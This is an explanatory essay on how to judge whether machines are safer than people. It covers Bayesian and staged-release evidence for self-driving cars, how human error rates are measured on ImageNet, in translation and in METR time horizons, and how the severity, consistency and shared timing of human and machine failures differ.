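The calculation in *Driving to Safety* leaves out anything known about the car before its road test, although its makers have already run it in simulators, driven it on tracks and checked parts of its code. An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to include this evidence by turning it into a *prior*, an estimate of how probable different failure rates are before the road test, and then updating the prior with the test results.

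Normally the assessor has to start with a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify so much detail, so assessors often choose a mathematically convenient prior. If the test has few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on that choice. Researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere have developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to avoid this. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that they can defend, considers every prior that fits those beliefs, and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

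Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, consider an assessor who is 90% confident before the road test that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The other 10% could belong to any worse failure rate. The least favourable choice is a rate just above the human one, because a car with that rate misses the target but is more likely than any worse car to finish the test without a failure. The assessor therefore compares a car 100 times safer than people with one slightly worse than people, starting with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car. Being 95% confident in the safe car requires odds of 19 to 1, so a clean record has to be a little more than twice as likely for the safe car as for the bad one. This happens after 69 million miles, when the safe car has a 99% chance of a clean record and the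 bad car has a 47% chance.

An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles. For one who starts with 50%, the same formula gives about 273 million, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure.

A strong prior thus saves about 200 million miles, but the remaining 69 million only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. Most of that confidence comes from believing that the car is 100 times safer than people, a much stronger claim than the one the test is meant to support. Zhao and colleagues think such a belief might be justified by a safety subsystem simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, but they admit that justifying strong enough priors for cars is an unsolved problem. Engineers have also missed serious faults despite careful verification. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of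 failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

If someone dies during the test, the conservative method becomes much more demanding. To show after one death that its cars kill fewer than 0.41 people per 100 million miles, a company would need 1.15 billion miles under a Bayesian method that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, but 3.9 billion under the conservative method. The conservative method requires more because the least favourable prior is now one in which the safe car is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the car is the bad one. Even this method depends on numbers that are hard to defend. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in a million billion miles, and a limit of one in a thousand billion would have reduced the requirement to 2.2 billion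 miles.

The method works much better for modest requirements. For example, a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs might be allowed one failure per 1,000 miles. If an assessor is 90% confident before testing that it fails at most once in 10,000 miles, the assessor needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to show that it meets the requirement. The 3/*n* bound would require 3,000.

Aviation regulators have faced the same problem for decades. They want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this would take 3 billion failure-free hours. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western regulators therefore don't ask for statistical proof that software is free of design faults, and instead accept evidence that its developers followed good practice. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks that include statistical testing,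 but usually for systems with less extreme requirements.

Conservative inference can also apply evidence from one setting to another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual choice between reusing old results in full and discarding them. In their example, a car tested in winter must be shown to fail in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios in each season. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The method also requires a reason to think that the new conditions are no worse than the old, which is often missing when a company expands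 from easy roads to harder ones.

### The circularity

Only a large fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles in a reasonable time, but regulators want the results of that driving before they allow a large fleet. The website Understanding Robots calls this "a bit of a chicken-and-egg problem". It adds that even tens of millions of miles on a private track would reveal little, because public roads are far more chaotic.

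Companies can test on public roads with restrictions, but these weaken the evidence. In San Francisco, the robotaxi company Zoox takes most of its passengers from one storefront to a dozen or so destinations that it has picked, perhaps because they are easy to reach. Tesla's robotaxis cover much of the Bay Area, but with a safety driver behind the wheel. If that driver brakes and there is no crash, it isn't clear whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Analysts can simulate what would have followed, but the result depends on the model they use, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

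Full simulation is cheap enough to cover the necessary distances. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues, which is close to the distance Kalra and Paddock say is needed to show a 20% improvement. Simulation exposes faults, lets developers repeat a dangerous scene after every update, and can justify a stronger prior. But developers can't simply put simulated miles into the 3/*n* formula, because a simulator contains only the situations its makers included, in the proportions they chose. If there is a one in ten chance that they left out a situation in which the car kills people, simulation alone can't raise confidence in the car above 90%, however many miles it covers without a failure.

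Near misses and takeovers by safety drivers happen often enough to be measured on real roads. Zhao, Robu and colleagues used eight statistical models of software improvement to analyse 528 takeovers that Waymo had reported over 51 months. After they corrected the models for past bias, their best estimate of the median distance to the next takeover was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. The latest update may have made the car much more dangerous, and this would not show up in the trend until the next failure. A safety driver who comes to trust the car may also take over less readily when it matters. And if regulators judge companies by their takeovers, companies have a reason to reduce takeovers instead of making the cars safer.

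The records have to be detailed as well. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether to stop a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can intervene needlessly or overlook a real danger, but a crude log may record only that it failed, without showing which error it made. They found that assessors who rely on such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

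### Releasing the machine in stages

Developers can also release the machine gradually and learn from each stage. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share liability, along with regulations that change as the results come in. Bishop and colleagues worked out how quickly such a release may grow, and call the process *bootstrapping* confidence. They estimate how likely the fleet is to get through its next period of operation without a mishap, which takes much less evidence than showing that the failure rate is low enough over the car's whole lifetime.

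In the simplest version, the assessor starts with some probability that the car has no dangerous design fault and so will never cause a mishap. If it does have a fault, the worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident that there is no fault and wants to run the fleet for five times as long as it has already run. The worst fault would have had about a 70% chance of staying hidden until now and would have an 83% chance of appearing during the further running. Because the assessor gave a fault only a 10% chance at the start, the risk of a mishap in that period is about 6%.

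A weaker prior allows much less expansion. To be 95% confident of a period without mishaps, an assessor who is 92% sure that there is no fault can allow at most five times as much operation as the fleet has already completed. One who is 82% sure can allow only the same amount again, and one who is 50% sure can allow a fifth as much. Before the first stage there is no past operation, so the decision to start depends entirely on the prior.

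A growing fleet also reaches its limit sooner. At the five-to-one ratio, a fleet of constant size may run for another five years after one safe year. If a factory adds cars to the fleet at a steady rate, it may run for only about another year and a half.

Fleets can grow much faster than that. According to Understanding Robots, Tesla had around 25 driverless cars in Texas in April 2026 and at least 158 a few months later, before good data on their safety existed. If 25 cars ran for four months without a mishap, that would be 100 car-months. At five to one, this would justify 500 more, which 158 cars would use up in just over three months.

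Bishop and colleagues think it is plausible to assume "no dangerous fault" for a self-moving crane in a factory or a truck in a mine, where a simple safety monitor may be enough. For cars sold to the public, they assume only that the failure rate is probably very low, which works for a short early period. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and accepts a 10% risk of a mishap. The company can run one car for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third, and these 13 car-months then justify 39 more.

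The calculation also holds only if the car and its surroundings stay the same or improve. A single mishap removes all the confidence gained, even though an acceptable car will eventually have one. For example, a car that causes one fatal crash per 100 million miles has about a 10% chance of causing one in its first 10 million.

An early stage of release with no deaths is only weak evidence that a car is safer than human drivers. A car three times as deadly as human drivers has a 72% chance of killing nobody in 10 million miles. But if 30 companies each tested a car that bad over this distance, the cars would kill about ten people in total, far fewer than if the companies had released them everywhere. Limiting harm this way is the best reason to release cars in stages. Early stages can also provide useful evidence about more common failures. Human drivers would have about 19 reported crashes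 in 10 million miles, and a car with half their crash rate would show a statistically significant improvement in about three out of four tests of that length.

Staged release therefore makes the circularity less dangerous but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to allow the first cars onto the road before anyone can show that they are safer than human drivers. The company then has to keep the fleet at each size long enough to collect the results, and regulators should decide in advance which results would stop the expansion. If the company updates its software or moves to harder streets between stages, it has to explain why the earlier miles still count as evidence.

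## How human error rates are measured in the laboratory

To measure how often people make mistakes in tasks such as labelling photographs or translating news articles, researchers usually give them the same test as the machine and mark their answers. They need a test because hardly anyone counts these mistakes at work, whereas developers of driverless cars can use government counts of road deaths to see how often human drivers kill. The measured error rate depends heavily on who takes the test, how they prepare for it and who wrote the answer key.

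### One labeller and 1,500 photographs

The 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet comes from the collection's annual competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They could name five for each photograph, and an answer counted as correct if any of them matched the official label. In 2014 the winning program, GoogLeNet, got 6.7% of the 100,000 test images wrong.

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky and colleagues compared this with human performance. They built a web page that showed a test image next to the list of categories, with 13 example pictures of each category. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know that the right category was on the list, so the researchers relied on two labellers who practised first.

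The first labeller practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, getting 76 of them wrong, or 5.1%. GoogLeNet got 102 of the same images wrong. The second labeller practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 test images and got 12.0% wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's error rate on those images. Only the first labeller's error rate became famous.

Overlooking the correct category in the list, which has little to do with eyesight, caused almost half of the second labeller's mistakes and about 18 of the first labeller's 76. Without those 18, the first labeller's well-known error rate would have been 3.9%.

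A year later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported a program with an error rate of 4.94%, to their knowledge the first published result to surpass humans in this competition. On 1,500 images, that rate is 74 errors, two fewer than the labeller made. Chance typically moves a count of that size by eight or nine, so the result did not show that the program was better than the one person whose score it beat. He and colleagues also wrote that their result did not mean machines recognise objects better than people in general.

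### Five labellers and a new answer key

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the comparison much more carefully. They first revised the answer key, which allowed only one label per image. A photograph of a desk may also contain a screen and a coffee mug, and one wedding picture was officially labeled "picket fence" because of a fence in the background. Allowing five guesses makes up for this but can make other images too easy. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so anyone who sees a turtle can name all five. Three of the researchers spent three months checking 182,597 answers that 72 programs had given on about 40,000 images, and marked every acceptable one. They found that 18% of the original images had more than one correct label. People and programs then got one guess, which could match any correct label.

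Five members of the team then trained for about two months. They practised telling similar animals apart, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog show judge with 20 years of experience. For the test, each labelled 2,000 images and could look at 100 example pictures per category. They spent a median of 26 seconds on an image but sometimes as long as 40 minutes, and the whole test took a median of 36 hours.

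Half of the test images came from the original collection. On these, the five people erred between 2.7% and 8.1% of the time, and the best program available in 2020 erred 4.5% of the time. The other half came from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the study's authors had collected for an earlier paper by closely following the original procedure. Each person's error rate on the newer images stayed within one percentage point of their rate on the originals, but this small distribution shift raised the best program's error rate to 10.4%, about twice the human average.

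Whether people or programs make fewer errors also depends on the mix of categories. People had the most trouble with animals, especially the 118 breeds of dog. On the 590 categories of objects, the five people made errors on between 0.9% and 3.0% of the original images, and the best program on 5.0%. A warehouse sorting pictures of its stock should use the object figures, because the overall rate depends partly on how many dogs ImageNet includes.

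The five labellers were all co-authors of the study, because the team found it hard to motivate outsiders to do so much work. Their results show what committed people can achieve after long preparation, not how well an average person does. Shankar and colleagues suspect that more training would improve the results further.

In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) question whether "human accuracy" is a meaningful quantity at all. They cite a 1991 study in which three experiments on the same collection of handwritten digits measured human error at 2.5%, 1.51% and 2.37%. Researchers should establish that something exists as a single quantity before they measure it, but Hardt and Recht complain that they often skip this step and accept the result of any improvised test on any group of people.

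A rule that refers only to "the average human" has a serious problem, because it doesn't say which people to measure or under what working conditions. It could instead specify "the clerks who now sort this company's photographs, at their usual speed." That group has a definite error rate, but the company has to measure it itself, because a published figure for "human-level" performance describes other people doing a different job.

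Hardt and Recht also object that comparing error rates takes the task for granted. Some American courts use statistical models to predict which defendants will fail to appear for trial, and jail those at high risk. But defendants often miss court because they lack transport or childcare, or have inflexible working hours, and a court could help with those problems instead. Even if a model predicted better than every judge, using it to jail defendants might be a worse policy than giving them bus tickets.

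### The mean, the median and the best person

How researchers summarise several people's test scores in one number can decide whether a machine passes. Suppose that five people err on 2%, 4%, 5%, 12% and 12% of cases. Their mean error rate is 7%, their median is 5% and the best of them errs on 2%. A machine that errs on 6% of cases would pass if the standard were the mean, but fail if it were the median or the best score.

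The same thing happens with the scores that Shankar and colleagues published:

| Human benchmark | Invented group (machine: 6%) | ImageNet (best program: 4.5%) | ImageNetV2 (best program: 10.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Median | 5% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Best person | 2% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

On the original images, the best program passes if it is compared with the mean human error rate and fails if it is compared with the median. Its error rate differs from each by only two or three errors per 1,000 images, so chance could easily reverse either result.

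The mean is the right choice for predicting total errors if it is weighted by how much work each person does. If the two people who err on 12% of cases handle 5% of the work each, and the other three handle 30% each, the group errs on 4.5% of its cases. Using the machine, which errs on 6%, would then add errors, even though its rate is below the simple mean of 7%. The median describes a typical person but does not reflect how bad the worst ones are. The best person is a sensible benchmark if that person could do all the work.

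The best score in a group is also partly luck. If five people all have a true error rate of 5% and each labels 1,000 images, the lowest of their five scores will be about 4.2% on average. A larger group will produce a better "best human" even if nobody in it is more skilled. Researchers can avoid this by picking the best person using one set of cases and measuring that person's error rate on another.

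An even stricter benchmark pools people's answers. In the 2014 experiment, both labellers worked on the same 204 images. The first got 11 wrong and the second 24, but both were wrong on only five. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore estimated that an "optimistic" human, who is right whenever either labeller is right, would get 2.4% wrong. Achieving this in practice would require knowing which labeller to believe on the 25 images that only one got right.

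Human scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles for testing AI systems, involve a similar choice. People solved 60% of the puzzles on average, but at least two people solved each one. A program that solves 80% therefore does much better than the average person but much worse than the group. The group can have a perfect record even if no one in it solved every puzzle. If nine people try a puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed more than 99% of the time, so a large enough group of average solvers can reach almost 100%. The group's record is good evidence that the puzzles are solvable, but an employer couldn't get the same error rate by hiring one person.

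### Sentences and whole articles

Translation has no list of correct answers, so researchers ask people to judge the quality. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. They defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of the machine's translations and their ratings of human ones.

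Under this definition, a system has reached parity unless a test shows that humans are better. A car developer has to collect enough miles to show that its car is better than human drivers, but here a small or careless test makes parity easier to reach, because it is less likely to detect a real difference. Hassan and colleagues collected a substantial sample of at least 1,827 ratings for each system and threw out raters who failed to notice deliberately damaged sentences. But the remaining raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time, from 0 to 100.

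Microsoft's best system scored 69.0 on average, and a new human translation that the team commissioned for the test scored 68.5. An older human translation, from the competition that supplied the articles, scored only 62.1. The system was level with the new translation and clearly better than the older one. Hassan and colleagues knew that the older translation contained errors and based their claim on the new one.

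In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) changed how people judged the same two translations. They hired professional translators with an average of almost 14 years of experience. Half saw the Chinese original and chose the translation that expressed its meaning better, while the others saw only the two English versions and chose the one in better English. Each translator judged some isolated sentences and some complete articles.

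| What the professionals judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The professionals, like the crowd workers, had no significant preference when they judged single sentences. When they judged whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. They preferred the quality of the English in the human version in both cases, and the share who chose the machine version fell from 32% for sentences to 22% for articles.

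A likely reason is that some errors can't be seen in a single sentence. One article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees one of these names alone might find it acceptable, but a reader of the whole article would think there were three apps. The Microsoft system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep the name consistent.

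The experiment had few raters, and they often disagreed. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), a larger follow-up, found further weaknesses in the original test. Only half of the "Chinese" articles were originally written in Chinese. The rest were translations from English, which tend to use simpler language and should be easier for a machine to translate back. The results also depended on who did the rating. Two professional translators ranked the human version significantly above Microsoft's, while three language-technology researchers saw a smaller difference that was not significant. The human translations also contained significantly fewer errors, and error counts are closer than preferences to what a release rule needs.

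These results are for a 2018 system, so they don't show how good machine translation is today. The same flaw could affect any test where a machine's work looks fine in small pieces. As machines improve, their remaining errors become harder to spot, so testers need better judges and more context.

### Timing people instead of counting their errors

Tests of newer AI systems often involve long tasks, such as fixing a program or training a model. For these, the research organisation METR mainly measures how long people take. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the 50% time horizons of AI agents. METR expects a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed on half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours.

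METR measures human times by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally receive the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If five experts try a task, and two finish in four hours while three fail, it counts as a four-hour task, and the 60% failure rate does not affect the result. The time horizon therefore relates the AI's success rate to human speed, while a release rule has to compare failure rates.

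Even human completion times are uncertain for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, but that it had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. On the day in May when it added a preview version of Claude Mythos to its chart, METR also warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

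The 50% threshold is useful for tracking progress, but a system that fails half the time is far from ready to work unsupervised. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter. It fits a logistic curve to success rates. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of 96 minutes. If the curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take people about two minutes or less.

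The present tasks are too few to show that a system fails less than 1% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 300 independent tasks without a failure, and METR has 228 of all lengths. These come from about 80 families of similar tasks, so they are not fully independent (METR, 2026). Repeating each task helps less than it seems to, because the result is often the same every time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon, and adds that a few broken tasks could distort it. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, though from a much lower starting point.

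METR has records of how often its human experts failed, but it gives them little weight. According to the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, this is because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. The post uses the records anyway to look for the task length at which people and AI succeed equally often. This is closer to the release rule because it compares AI with people instead of with a fixed 50% success rate.

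The result is extremely sensitive to how hard the people tried. The calculation also appears under the title *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. Its author concedes in a comment that if well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes. The author's estimate of when AI reaches human level would move much less, from early to late 2026. A forecaster might accept that uncertainty, but a regulator deciding whether to release a particular model could not use a benchmark that varies between half an hour and hundreds of thousands of years.

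### What a fair comparison requires

People and the machine should do the same task with the same information, enough time and a reason to try, and be scored against the same answer key. For a release decision, however, identical laboratory conditions may be too unlike the conditions at work. METR gives people and AI agents equally little background, and notes that professionals in their own jobs know much more about the project. The test is fair to both sides, but it would overrate a machine meant to replace an experienced employee. In the ImageNet tests, everyone classified the same photographs, but the programs had learned from 1.2 million images, while the first human labellers could look at 13 examples per category. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the people who now do the job would have had more examples.

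Time limits can distort measured error rates in either direction. A translator who sees one sentence at a time does worse than usual, and a researcher who spends 40 minutes on a photograph of a terrier does better than people who sort photographs for a living. For a release decision, the people and the system should each have the time they would normally get.

Researchers routinely remove participants who aren't paying attention, as both translation studies did with their raters. This is sensible when people act as judges, but when the aim is to measure human error, it removes some of the errors that should be counted, because employees also get tired and bored. A benchmark based only on attentive volunteers will be harder for a machine to beat than the workforce it would replace. Researchers could instead include test cases in people's ordinary work, with their agreement, and count the mistakes.

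Readers can judge these matters only if researchers describe what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers should also justify summarising human scores with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details were missing from every report.

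The answer key is the hardest part to get right, because people usually write it. Russakovsky and colleagues found only five wrong labels in their 1,500 images, or 0.3%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that closer to 20% of ImageNet's validation images are mislabeled. Much of this difference probably comes from what each study counted as an error, since many images have several defensible labels. When people and machines both err on about 5% of images, that many doubtful labels could easily change which of them scores better.

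Collections of especially difficult images are even more vulnerable to labeling errors, because a program that correctly identifies a mislabeled photograph is marked wrong, which makes the photograph seem difficult. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, one such collection, have a wrong label. The estimate rests partly on the judgement of a single annotator, so the true share could be quite different.

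As in the example of the tumour scans, errors in the answer key favour a machine that has learned from the people who wrote it, and they can even reverse the result. Suppose a panel decides which of 1,000 photographs show a wolf and gets 50 of them wrong. A program trained on the same panel's earlier decisions repeats 40 of these mistakes and makes 30 others, so it is wrong 70 times. An independent expert is wrong 40 times, and only two of those mistakes are ones the panel also made. When the panel's answers are used as the key, the program is marked wrong 40 times, for its own 30 mistakes and for the ten photographs that it got right and the panel got wrong. The expert is marked wrong 86 times, for 38 real mistakes and 48 correct answers. The program therefore appears to make fewer than half as many errors as the expert, when it really makes 70 to the expert's 40.

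An independent source of truth, such as a DNA test of the animal, would reveal this. Without one, researchers can at least combine many opinions. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five people judged each proposed label, and the researchers used a statistical method to estimate how reliable each person was before combining their votes. They still had to leave out 3,163 of the 50,000 images, which ended up without any label. Removing unclear cases makes the scores easier to interpret, but such cases will still occur when a machine is in real use.

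People whose error rates are being measured also should not help write the answer key. Three of the five labellers in the 2020 ImageNet study had done so, and they tried to limit their advantage by staying away from the images for six months. The other two had never seen the test images, and both still made fewer errors than the best program, so memory is less likely to explain the human results.

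For some tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is offensive, no correct answer exists independent of people's opinions. Suppose two moderators agree with each other on 85% of comments, and a program agrees with each of them on 85%. The program is then about as interchangeable with either moderator as they are with each other. Its developers can report that level of agreement, but they can't turn it into a failure rate without deciding whose opinion counts as correct.

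## When human and machine failures differ in kind

Even with a perfect answer key, a human and a machine that fail equally often can cause very different harm, because a failure rate counts every failure once, however bad it is and whoever it affects.

### Many minor errors or a few severe ones

Suppose that in 10,000 cases people make 99 minor errors and one severe error, while a machine makes 57 minor errors and three severe ones. The machine passes the release rule because it makes 60 errors in total, 40% fewer than the people's 100. To compare the harm, let one severe error equal *w* minor ones. The people then cause 99 + *w* units of harm and the machine causes 57 + 3*w*. These totals are equal when *w* = 21, so the machine does more harm if a severe error counts for more than 21 minor ones.

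If the minor error is an unnecessary follow-up appointment and the severe one is a missed cancer, most people would put *w* far above 21. If the minor error is a late parcel and the severe one is a lost parcel, *w* might be lower. Testing can't determine *w*, because it is a judgement about harm, but developers can report the break-even weight and let regulators decide whether the real weight is above or below it. Regulators don't need to make that judgement if the machine makes fewer errors of both kinds, because it then does less harm at any weight.

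Severe errors are also the hardest to count. Researchers would need about 8,000 cases each for the people and the machine to have an 80% chance of showing that the machine errs less often overall, and about 80,000 each to have the same chance of showing that it makes severe errors more often. A company could therefore test the overall rate well and never find out that severe errors had tripled. The severity of a failure can also depend on what the machine does next, as when a Cruise robotaxi tried to pull over after a collision and dragged the pedestrian trapped underneath it.

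### Do people and machines fail on the same cases?

A person and a machine can have the same failure rate without ever failing on the same case. This matters because people protect themselves against mistakes they understand. A pedestrian knows that drivers see badly at dusk, but doesn't know what conditions cause a car's camera system to make errors.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called *error consistency*. It shows how far two decision-makers are right and wrong on the same cases, beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong should be

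*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

If the share actually observed is *c*_obs, error consistency is

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

A κ of 1 means that two decision-makers fail on exactly the same cases, and a κ of 0 means that their errors overlap only as much as they would by chance.

Suppose a person and a machine each get 100 of 1,000 images wrong. By chance they would share ten errors, and *c*_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they share 40 errors, each makes another 60 alone, so they are both right or both wrong on 880 images. Then κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.33. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate decision-makers as the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the same overlap.

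Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 image-recognition networks. In one experiment, they used 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The last column of the table applies some of the results to the example above, where each side makes 100 errors.

| Who is compared | κ | Shared errors out of 100 |
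|---|---|---|
| Independent decision-makers | 0 | 10 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.068 | 16 |
| Two people | 0.331 | 40 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network inspired by the brain | 0.711 | 74 |

The networks made very similar mistakes to one another, but their mistakes had little in common with people's. AlexNet, from 2012, was about as consistent with people as the newer networks were. On silhouettes, however, more accurate networks made errors that were more like people's.

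Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found a similar pattern in 13 programs trained on labels that crowd workers had given to 40,000 small photographs. Many of those labels were wrong. On 10,000 other photographs, the programs were right 84.5% to 90.0% of the time and the workers about 82%. The programs tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when trained on different workers' labels, but the workers made different ones. On photographs where the programs' confidence was low, the workers did better. But both had trouble with photographs that took people a long time to label.

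κ can be low even when the machine's errors are not strange. If a person is right 90% of the time and a machine 98%, κ cannot exceed about 0.31, even if the person also makes every error the machine makes. If the machine never fails, κ is zero. The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculated that, even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed an earlier comparison of people with 52 networks, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the networks, but they could not tell from the data which networks were most like people.

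### Has the gap narrowed?

A few current models are now as consistent with people in recognising silhouettes as people are with each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier experiments. People were right 71.9% of the time, and 34 models were more accurate. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Of those 34 models, only Claude Opus 4.6, with a κ of 0.589, and three versions of GPT-5 were at least that consistent with people. ResNet-50 scored 0.315 on the same images.

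Later models are not necessarily more human-like. Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, but its κ was only 0.389. With 80 images, some of that difference could be due to chance.

Results on distorted photographs are less encouraging. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) had 19 people classify photographs broken into mosaics, covered with stickers or distorted in other ways that models were unlikely to have seen in training. The best models matched or beat the best people, but their error consistency with people was in the same range as for older models, from about 0 to 0.4. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy and found that no model tested came close to the consistency between people. Models trained on both images and text were the most reliably human-like.

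Studies of text tasks give mixed results too. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and AI agents answered questions about collections of documents with similar accuracy, but κ between them was only 0.06 to 0.24. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), however, found that 142 people and 46 language models made similar errors in everyday reasoning about causes. People were right 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time, but its answers followed the human pattern less closely than those of some weaker models. Developers therefore have to compare a new model's failures with people's on the task in question, because they can't assume that the two will be alike or that they will differ.

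### Failures that arrive together

The high consistency between machines leads to another danger, *shared failure*, in which many copies fail at once. This danger does not show up at all in a failure rate. Suppose 1,000 people each fail at their job on one day in 1,000, independently of each other. On average, one of them fails each day, and ten or more fail on the same day only about once in nine million days. Now replace them with 1,000 copies of a program that has one flaw, triggered everywhere at once on one day in 1,000. The average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 copies fail on the same day and none fail on the other 999.

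The difference matters when the capacity to handle failures is limited. A backup team that can deal with ten failures a day will handle nearly all of the people's failures. When all thousand copies fail at once, it handles ten and the other 990 do harm. A hospital can ask its doctors to reread a few scans, but not every scan taken that day. A power grid has enough spare capacity to cover the loss of a few plants, but losing many at once can cause a blackout. In traffic, one stalled car blocks a lane, while a thousand can keep ambulances from getting through.

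When harms just add up, their timing makes little difference. A thousand mislabelled holiday photographs are about as annoying on one day as spread over three years. A shared flaw can even be an advantage if copies of a system run into it at different times. If a self-driving car misjudges a rare type of trailer, its maker may notice after the first few crashes and correct every car, which nobody can do with a thousand human drivers. Human errors are not fully independent either, since black ice can make many drivers skid on the same morning.

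Repeated runs of one model tend to fail on the same cases. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models each tried three times to follow coloured paths in the same 300 images. Consistency between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

Buying systems from different companies may reduce shared errors less than one would expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. As a result, six leading models provided about as much evidence as two independent judges. Pairing a leading model with a weaker, openly available one reduced the correlation to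 0.07. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answer to science questions significantly more often than expected by chance, usually with high confidence.

Some of this overlap may come from the questions. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one dataset. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be far below one. But if those items are unusually hard, the models could all miss them without sharing a flaw. Whatever its cause, the overlap is equally bad for someone who relies on several models to catch each other's mistakes.

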